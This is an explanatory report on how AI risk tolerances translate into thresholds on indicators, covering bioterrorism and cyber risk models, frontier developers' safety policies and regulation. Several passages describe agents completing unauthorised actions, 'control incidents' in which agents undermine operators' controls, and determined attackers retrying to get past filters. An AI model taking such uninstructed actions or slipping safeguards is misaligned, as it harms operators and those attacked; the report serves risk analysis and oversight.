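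Past records don't settle the matter either, because forecasters in the tournament disagreed about whether to count only confirmed uses of biological weapons or also attempts and suspected cases. Most counted only events that had clearly happened, which gave a historical rate of zero for most of the biological weapons questions.

### How far apart the estimates are

With so little to correct them, experts' estimates remain very far apart. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the 77 estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the low end of that range would mean five expected deaths a year and the high end 1,000.

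If a government set a limit of 0.1% on yearly risk, a quarter of this panel would put the actual risk at least 20 times below the limit, and another quarter would put it at least ten times above. The median estimate of 0.3% is over the limit, but it doesn't show that panelists disagree about whether the risk exceeds the limit at all.

Keeping only the best forecasters would not remove the disagreement. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. Estimates moved closer together in the follow-up survey, but by then people had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

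The spread between experts' best estimates also leaves out how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that disagreement between people accounted for about half of the variance in forecasts, and each person's uncertainty accounted for the rest. If the same were true of epidemic risk, a chart of everyone's best estimates would show only about half of the variance.

### Questions that can be scored sooner

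A regulator can break a rare event into steps and test the forecasts for each. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the effect of AI enabling another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty. A trial can measure how many students succeed at the synthesis step, although nobody can verify the 0.6% estimate.

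Williams suggests other questions whose answers will be known within a few years, such as what share of synthetic DNA companies voluntarily screen their orders, how many people graduate in virology, and how quickly AI improves at biology. Forecasts on these questions would show whether a panel understands the safeguards and how many people have relevant skills. They also depend less on guesses about future policy than a forecast of an epidemic does.

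In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term catastrophic risks, so good scores on such questions don't show whose estimate of the final risk to believe. The seven biological risk experts who completed the final survey put the chance of human extinction from a pathogen by 2100 at 1%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' figure. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Either their overall estimates didn't follow from their views on those routes, or the experts had in mind other routes that they weren't asked about. More questions about individual steps could help show which explanation is right.

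Repeating the laboratory trial is the best way to score forecasts early. After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran only from 6% to 7.5%. In an AI group of 77 people, the only result in that range is five successes, which would occur less than a fifth of the time even if the true rate were exactly 7%. A regulator that wants to score these forecasts should therefore ask each forecaster for a full range and pay for a larger trial.

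The survey should also ask forecasters what they would conclude from each possible result. Parry and colleagues did this for a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did. Given that result, the forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Having such answers on record would make it harder for forecasters to explain away an unwelcome result. AI passed the virology test earlier than forecasters expected, which is a reason to survey them again after the result and check whether they change their estimates as much as they said they would.

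## Turning a risk estimate into a threshold on an indicator

A regulator that wants to use a panel's risk estimate has to translate it into values of indicators that developers can observe, such as test scores, rates of misbehaviour and how often their safeguards fail. Developers can't use the estimate alone to decide when to act, because nobody can observe changes in the yearly chance of a disaster.

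*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, derives thresholds from a risk tolerance. A risk model breaks the path from an AI system to a harm into steps and puts a number on each, linking the tolerance to a key risk indicator (KRI) and a key control indicator (KCI). The result is a rule that if the KRI reaches one threshold, the KCI must reach another. If a developer's safeguards fall short, it must pause development until they are good enough.

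### Why any two values determine the third

In the agent-run example, the tolerance was at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that agents cause damage above £100 million. Suppose people run agents 10 million times a year, and one in every 100 million completed unauthorised actions does that much damage. Let k be the number of attempted unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs (the KRI) and c the share of attempts that safeguards stop (the KCI). Agents then complete 10,000 × k × (1 − c) unauthorised actions a year, and the yearly chance of the disaster is about

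10,000 × k × (1 − c) / 100,000,000 = k × (1 − c) / 10,000

The agents stay within the tolerance as long as k × (1 − c) is no more than 1.

| What the regulator knows or fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of 1 in 10,000; 4 attempts per 1,000 runs | Safeguards must stop at least 75% of attempts |
| Tolerance of 1 in 10,000; safeguards that stop 90% | Attempts must not exceed 10 per 1,000 runs |
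| 8 attempts per 1,000 runs; safeguards that stop 50% | The yearly risk is 4 in 10,000 |

The last row describes a developer that publishes thresholds for its models and safeguards but no tolerance. It has still accepted a level of risk, four times the regulator's limit, without writing it down. SaferAI's researchers think AI companies generally work this way. They also note that few safeguards exist against the most severe harms, so in practice the KCI is often largely fixed and a developer can stay within the tolerance only by limiting its models' capabilities.

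The permitted rate is only as accurate as the risk model used to calculate it. If people run three times as many agents, the permitted rate falls to a third, even though each agent behaves as before. If one completed action in 10 million causes the disaster, rather than one in 100 million, the permitted rate falls to a tenth. Nobody has data on how often a completed action would cause the disaster, so that figure would have to come from expert judgement.

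### Where a tolerance comes from

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is probably the best-known tolerance in engineering, and it came from accident records. *AMJ 25.1309*, a European advisory text, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft system failures caused about 10% of those accidents, according to the aviation training company Sassofia (2024), or about one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can occur at a hundredth of that rate, or once per billion hours.

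The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. SaferAI's framework presents it as the acceptable frequency of all catastrophic accidents combined, which makes aviation look about 100 times stricter than it is. The division matters for AI too, because a regulator has to divide its total tolerance among the types of risk. Suppose a regulator accepts $400 million a year in AI-enabled damage and allots $40 million to each of ten types of attack. If there turn out to be 20 types, the total could reach $800 million even if each type stays within $40 million.

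A regulator can extend a tolerance to a machine that has no accident record. The EU's aviation regulator planned to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. But the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance, makes an exception for equipment such as emergency lighting, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate a probability. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI regulator could likewise require a specific safeguard against harms whose probability nobody can estimate, without claiming to know how much risk remains.

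The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, based its safety goals on the other risks people face, rather than on the record of reactor accidents. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Cancer deaths caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of cancer deaths from all other causes. For example, if the yearly risk of dying in other accidents is 5 in 10,000, the first limit is 5 in 10 million.

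The 0.1% figure was a judgement, and many industry commenters wanted 1%. The NRC issued a first version of the goals in 1983, evaluated it, and adopted the final policy in 1986. The policy influenced later regulation, including decisions about safety improvements at existing plants, though it was not a regulation itself.

This approach is easier to copy for AI because it doesn't need a record of AI disasters. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI policy research non-profit GovAI, puts the damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A limit of 0.1% would allow AI to add $500 million a year, or from $100 million to $1 billion given the uncertainty. Some AI companies' policies treat $100 billion of damage, 200 times the $500 million figure, as the point where they need more safeguards. The comparison with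 the nuclear goals is rough, since those goals protect individuals from death and most cybercrime costs money. A limit based on background risk also rises if that risk rises. The regulator should therefore fix the reference year, or damage that AI causes this year would loosen next year's limit.

SaferAI argues in its framework that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as they do in aviation. Until they do, it says, developers should publish their own, consult the public and justify any departure from other industries' norms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer it assessed had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) leaves more of the judgement to companies. It says they must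 weigh the benefits to defenders, because many cyber skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. Other people would bear most of the harm, which is a good reason not to let developers choose the limit, even though they may well know those benefits best.

Whoever sets the tolerance also has to choose how severe a harm it covers, and the worst case isn't always the most useful. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* concludes that a $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly grid-specific safeguards. An AI system that let less skilled attackers do that much damage would probably already pose more serious risks elsewhere, and the most capable states may be able to do it without AI. A threshold based on a $10 billion attack may be more useful.

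### A worked example of the damage formula

For cyber attacks, the usual risk model multiplies four quantities:

expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 criminal groups use ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, against a certain kind of company. Each group makes 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage:

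20 × 5 × 2% × $10 million = $20 million

AI can raise all four numbers. Suppose it brings in more groups (a multiplier of 1.5), lets each make more attempts (1.2), makes success more likely (1.5) and increases the damage (1.1). Together these multiply the total by 2.97:

30 × 6 × 3% × $11 million = $59.4 million

If the regulator's tolerance is $40 million, safeguards have to cut the total by about a third.

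This is harder than it sounds, because criminals would do $20 million of damage even without AI, which no restriction on an AI model can prevent. AI adds $39.4 million, and safeguards have to remove $19.4 million of that, or 49%. If the safeguards work by denying attackers access to the dangerous abilities, they have to keep out about half the attackers.

A filter that blocks half of all harmful requests would keep out fewer than half of determined attackers, because they can try again. If a filter blocks 90% of requests and each try is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through. To keep out half of these attackers, the filter would have to block about 93% of requests. The KCI should therefore measure the share of determined attackers who fail, not the share of requests the filter blocks.

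The next table changes only the multiplier for the chance of success.

| Multiplier for success | Expected annual damage | Cut needed in total damage | Share of AI's contribution to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $39.6 million | None | None |
| 1.2 | $47.5 million | 16% | 27% |
| 1.5 | $59.4 million | 33% | 49% |
| 2.0 | $79.2 million | 49% | 66% |
| 3.0 | $118.8 million | 66% | 80% |

Two experts who disagree about one number could therefore disagree about whether the model needs any safeguards. Errors in several numbers compound. If all four multipliers were 20% higher, the damage would be $123 million, and if all four were 20% lower, it would be $24 million.

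An attack succeeds only if every step works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps. Four steps with chances of 50%, 40%, 25% and 40% give the 2% in the example. If AI raises the third from 25% to 37.5%, the total rises to 3%, but even perfect help with that step couldn't raise it above 8%. Looking at the steps separately shows where a safeguard would reduce the risk most. However, a model that leaves out an alternative route would understate the risk. If attackers can get in by tricking an employee (30%) or through a software flaw (20%), and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 44%, which is higher than the chance for either route alone.

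Expected damage is also an average over many years. If an average of two attacks succeed each year, about one year in 20 would have five or more by chance, causing over $40 million in damage, even without any help from AI. One bad year would therefore not prove that AI had raised expected damage above the limit. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a given amount. The tolerance in the agent-run example takes this form.

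### Nine models of real cyber attacks

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine risk models built on this formula, for attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They first estimated the damage without AI, using case studies and data from governments, police and security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. An expert reviewed each baseline. In their companion paper on the method, they report that, as a check, they secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in one model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, though it comes from a single reviewer.

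To connect test scores to damage, the team used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. For several tasks, it asked experts what each number in the formula would be if that task were the hardest an AI model could do. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part, using the IDEA protocol. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required up to 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

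With the best AI models of the time, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop seems to be an artefact of the experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so lowered the averages.

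The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'. A threshold based on the simulated experts' estimates might therefore be far too loose.

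The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as which attacks AI helps most. They expect their method to underestimate harms dominated by rare, extreme events, and recommend modelling those separately. They left out safeguards, assuming that determined attackers could get around them, so the study estimates the risk but does not produce a KCI threshold.

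### Adding the safeguards

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) extended the calculation to safeguards in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They rejected Cybench as the indicator because leading models had too little room left to improve on it. The best model in the December 2025 study had solved 55% of its tasks, but by July 2026 the top score was about 93%. They chose instead a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no model released before 2026 had completed. Two models released in April 2026 did complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

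They propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once its completion rate is distinguishable from zero. The test has to fix how much text the model may process, because the completion rate keeps rising with a larger budget. They require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result, but with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement (the lower end is about 0.3% for one success in ten runs). Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would take three successes in ten runs.

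Anterola and colleagues started from GovAI's figure of $500 billion and estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. A limit of $500 million would require reducing it to 0.74%.

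These percentages depend on the researchers' assumptions about attackers and safeguards, so they illustrate what a KCI threshold would look like rather than what it should be. The $1 billion figure comes from a Californian law, where it applies to a single incident rather than a year's total. The estimate also leaves out any benefit to defenders, although the researchers think AI can already help stop common attacks such as phishing, which cause almost three-quarters of the added damage. If AI cancelled out all of that added damage, $18.25 billion would remain, and access would still have to fall to about 5.5%. The need for strong safeguards is therefore more certain than the exact level required.

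The trigger does not follow from the $1 billion limit. Anterola and colleagues say that it would stay the same even if the damage figures changed, because it marks the point at which models go from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it. That makes the trigger easier to defend, but it means nobody has shown that a model just below it is safe enough. The 32-step attack also may not remain a useful indicator for long. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, so the attack probably no longer separates the leading models.

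### GovAI's estimate for bioterrorism

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report by Luca Righetti, applies similar reasoning to epidemics caused by a lone attacker. The inputs are the number of people with relevant education, the shares who could do the technical work, would try and would be stopped, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. The KRI is closer to harm than a test score because it includes a trial result, the increase in the share of science graduates who succeed at a laboratory task when they have AI. The table shows the outputs, with 90% ranges in brackets, if AI raises that share by 10 percentage points and also gives useful help with planning.

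| | Yearly chance without this AI | Yearly chance with it | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | From 2,000 to 14,000 |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | From 2,000 to 8,000 |

The two sets of estimates would lead to quite different safeguards, even though they look similar. Suppose a government would tolerate a risk of 0.5% a year. Under Righetti's central estimates, safeguards would have to remove 59% of the risk that AI adds, compared with only 20% under the reviewers' estimates. The figure would be about 97% at the top of Righetti's range, and no safeguards would be necessary at the bottom.

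Whether a risk reaches a threshold expressed in money also depends on the estimate of deaths. Righetti values 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, the level of damage that OpenAI's safety policy defines as severe. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per death, half that level.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also estimates the risk from self-spreading malicious programs, using attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. In a small survey of experts, the median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write the hardest part of such a program. The experts disagreed about which safeguards would reduce the risk most, so agreeing on the harm would not have been enough to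 set the KCI.

A cyber model is easier to check in principle than a model of epidemics, because cybercrime happens every day. But only large errors would be easy to detect. A 20% rise in cybercrime would cost $100 billion a year, and GovAI considers the data too incomplete to show such an increase directly.

### Whether test scores can stand for harm

Most company policies skip the risk model and tie safeguards directly to test scores or descriptions of what a model can do. Murray and colleagues object that a developer that never estimates risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that many thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence of real harm. It describes a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data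 from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. Leading models could solve only about a fifth of Cybench at that time, so models with low scores could still be used for real crime. But the criminal demanded at most $500,000 from each victim, far below the harms that company thresholds are meant to prevent.

The main reasons to use test scores as indicators are practical. Developers can cheaply run the same test on every model before release and get results within days. Trials with human participants take much longer, and incident reports arrive only after the harm. Experts can also estimate what a higher score would mean for risk before any model reaches it, which gives developers time to prepare safeguards.

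Uncertainty also remains when risk estimates replace scores, but it moves into the risk model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores that leave out uncertainty and the many ways harm can happen. A risk model with ranges at least shows which assumption people disagree about.

Jackson and colleagues propose combining several kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model gives criminals substantial help. The model then passes a hacking test that 90% of such models would pass, but so would 30% of models that give little help. The probability rises to

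(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

Next, investigators find traces of the model's code in malicious software. If such traces are five times as likely when the model gives substantial help, and independent of the test result, the probability rises to 79%. Either piece of evidence alone would have been less convincing. The regulator still needs a basis for the percentages, and it would count the same evidence twice if it treated two similar hacking tests as independent.

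Relaxing safeguards, like loosening a target, should need more justification than strengthening them. A regulator can reasonably let a test score alone trigger stronger safeguards. Before it lets a developer relax them, it should also ask for results from trials and from attempts to defeat the safeguards, and for any signs of criminal use, such as AI-generated code in malicious software.

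## What AI developers and governments have adopted, and how it has held up

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) tie safeguards to what each company's models can do. None gives a risk tolerance as a yearly probability of harm, so nobody can check whether the thresholds are strict enough to meet one. The table also includes Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared their 2025 policies with the others.

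| Developer and date of policy | Numbers in the thresholds | Point of comparison | What follows when a model crosses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI progress at twice its earlier rate, or AI that can replace all research staff at up to five times their cost | Progress without significant help from AI; for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, a world with the best models of 2023 | Planned safeguards and published risk reports; a promised delay only in some competitive situations |
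| OpenAI, April 2025 | Few | Existing routes to severe harm | At "High", no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | None | A world without generative AI | No general release until an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| Meta, July 2025 | None | Whether the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe | At "high", no release; at "critical", development stops |
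| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions; dishonesty in fewer than 1 in 2 cases | Fixed scores on two tests | No specific safeguard |

xAI's numbers are the easiest to check but have the weakest connection to harm. The first covers questions about biology and chemistry that the model should refuse, and the second comes from MASK, a test of honesty. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had linked neither figure to a particular threat or safeguard. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions and the attempts are independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Without a risk model, nobody can say whether that is dangerous. A model that lied in 49% of cases would also meet the second limit. Most companies avoid figures like these. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds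 in nine policies, but only xAI and Magic, an AI coding company, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

Anthropic's most precise threshold, for AI that automates AI research, is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the acceleration. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall, doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough, because it may not double progress. Although the threshold is an exact multiple, the baseline is partly a guess about how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help.

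Google DeepMind makes two comparisons. To decide whether a model has reached a critical level for misuse, it considers how much harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. In the earlier example, 10% of people completed a dangerous task without the new tools, 18% with the best existing model and 20% with a new one. Google DeepMind could find that such a model had crossed its threshold because it doubled the success rate. It could then approve the model because it added only two percentage points to what a poorly protected rival already offered, which would bring back the problem of risk creep.

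Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds a little below its critical levels, to give warning before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company's response may include moving the threshold, provided that it judges the model still far from the critical level and the risk acceptable. That makes sense if a test has turned out to be too easy. But the company's policy gives no figures for these thresholds, so outsiders relying on it couldn't tell how far one had moved. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the policy's latest version, calls that version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement.

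### A threshold in use

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, its highest threshold, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments, and published it the day after reaching it. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the finding and a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face had made work on monitoring, alignment and containment during training more urgent.

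The threshold therefore led OpenAI to act without waiting for proof, but it did not prevent release. AISI later said that its tests supported the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra is now one of the strongest publicly available models. OpenAI's policy allows this if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that the policy is a weak commitment because it specifies no level of assurance. Even people who agree that Astra crossed the threshold therefore have no agreed way to decide whether OpenAI's response was sufficient.

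### How outside assessors scored the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment so far. It scored 12 companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, usually because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

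The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the policy | Median score | Score from copying the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Even the best practice in the last row, which includes risk tolerances and thresholds, scores only 28%. That fits the developers' argument that nobody yet knows how to do this part well. The argument doesn't explain the first row, because companies need no new science to appoint an executive responsible for risk or involve internal auditors. The median score for appointing an executive was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving auditors.

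These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They also depend on the assessors' judgement. The researchers work at SaferAI and used its risk management framework as the standard, so the low scores partly show that companies have not adopted SaferAI's approach. The scores are still useful for comparing companies, because the same criteria applied to all 12. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies, so their scores may be out of date.

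The Future of Life Institute looked more closely at indicators and similarly found that those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies were mostly qualitative, with no clear link to specific test results. Both companies paired their indicators with required safeguards, but Anthropic gave no measurable standard for how well those safeguards had to work. Meta described dangerous scenarios without matching them to indicators of how well its safeguards worked. The institute found no public safety policy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

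### Who chooses the acceptable level

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, examined nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation and found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in these industries. Current rules for frontier AI mostly leave that decision to developers or keep the standard secret.

| Rule | Measurable risk level | Who chooses it |
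|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Required for each systemic risk, with safety margins | The developer, which must justify it |
| California's SB-53 | No level set for developers to stay below | The developer, in a framework it must publish |
| US testing framework under Executive Order 14409 | None published | A government group led by the National Security Agency |

The EU's code, which developers can sign as one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring what earlier sections described. In the Future of Life Institute's wording, developers that sign must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, explain how these guide their decisions, and allow for the possibility that safeguards fail. But each company proposes its own thresholds, so two companies could justify very different ones for the same threat.

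SB-53 applies to large developers and covers both the models they release and those they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company breaks its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is small for the largest developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $1 million about every five minutes by July 2026.

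The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because it punishes them for breaking promises but doesn't require the promises to be precise. If a developer promises to keep unauthorised actions below 4 per 1,000 runs, a regulator with access to its logs can show that it reached 5, but it is almost impossible to prove that a developer broke a promise to keep them "acceptably low".

Some developers now keep their legal commitments in documents separate from their main safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of its approach. Anthropic also addresses statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. Checking whether a company has loosened a promise therefore requires reading both kinds of document.

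In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes government pressure that made it hard to refuse. An export control order made Anthropic's leading models unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. The White House planned to keep the framework secret, so a developer can't predict whether its model will need a review or what result would be good enough.

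De Mooy accepts that some tests must stay classified but argues that the government can publish the threshold that triggers a review. It has done this for decades with encryption, publishing the key lengths that fall under export controls while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, the equivalent might be a list of abilities, such as carrying out a cyber attack without human help.

The best-known published numbers for frontier AI measure the computing power used in training. An earlier US federal rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's law uses 10²⁵. Regulators can apply such a threshold before training finishes, but De Mooy calls it a screen because it does not measure risk. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only a ninth as many in two years, which would put it well below the US threshold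 with the same abilities. Further training after the main run can also make a model more capable while using little additional computing power.

### Proposals for standards and for automated research

The UK has no law that sets risk levels for frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It argues that the government must ultimately make these decisions and be accountable to Parliament for them.

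Twelve days later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four principles for an international agreement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. They cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and benefit to the public. None includes a measurable level. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham hopes countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

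It is unclear whether those standards will contain limits or bind anyone. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute wanted to help the industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, and was not seeking to mandate requirements. There is also little evidence on which to base a limit. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If so, a standard for future models could require developers to test and report on their safeguards, but nobody could yet say what score would be enough.

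US agencies have made more progress on definitions. In October 2026 three of them published voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices define a near miss and a control incident, which is when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking don't count as control incidents, because the agent was following the attacker's instructions. A regulator could use this definition for the agent-run indicator, which until now had no standard numerator. It would still need the total number of runs and a rule for which actions are significant. The agencies set no acceptable rate and let a company's leaders decide when the risk is low enough to start or resume work.

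*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests a two-part plan in case governments need to control the pace of AI research carried out by AI. Governments would first specify the thresholds at which this automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, so they recommend only preparations that would be worthwhile anyway, starting with better information.

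Much of the best evidence on automated research is inside companies, and two bills in Congress would require them to report some of it. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the government confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research without being prompted. Unless regulators define "materially", companies may disagree about its meaning as much as they now do about "severe".

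### How commitments have loosened

Anthropic's policy is the easiest to follow over time because the company publishes a log of changes and its reasons for them. Several revisions before 2026 removed a specific number or narrowed a requirement.

| Date | Earlier commitment | Revision | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test with a sixfold safety buffer before a dangerous level | A general estimate of how further development would affect results | The science could not support a precise buffer |
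| October 2024 | Full assessment every three months | After six months of improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective computing power | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Capabilities don't fall neatly into levels |
| May 2025 | Security standard excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | Excluded all sophisticated insiders | The relevant threats did not depend on them |

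Each reason is plausible. The first two came with an admission by Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, that in some instances during the first year it did not fully meet its own requirements. One set of tests finished three days late, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Nobody could have identified these lapses if Anthropic had promised only to test "regularly" and leave "adequate" room for error, so the precise figures were useful. In the same update, Anthropic relaxed the testing interval and dropped the buffer.

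OpenAI made a larger change in April 2025, when it dropped its promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the new policy allowed OpenAI to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and that the company would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also reduced the number of risk levels to two and removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to usage rules and misuse investigations.

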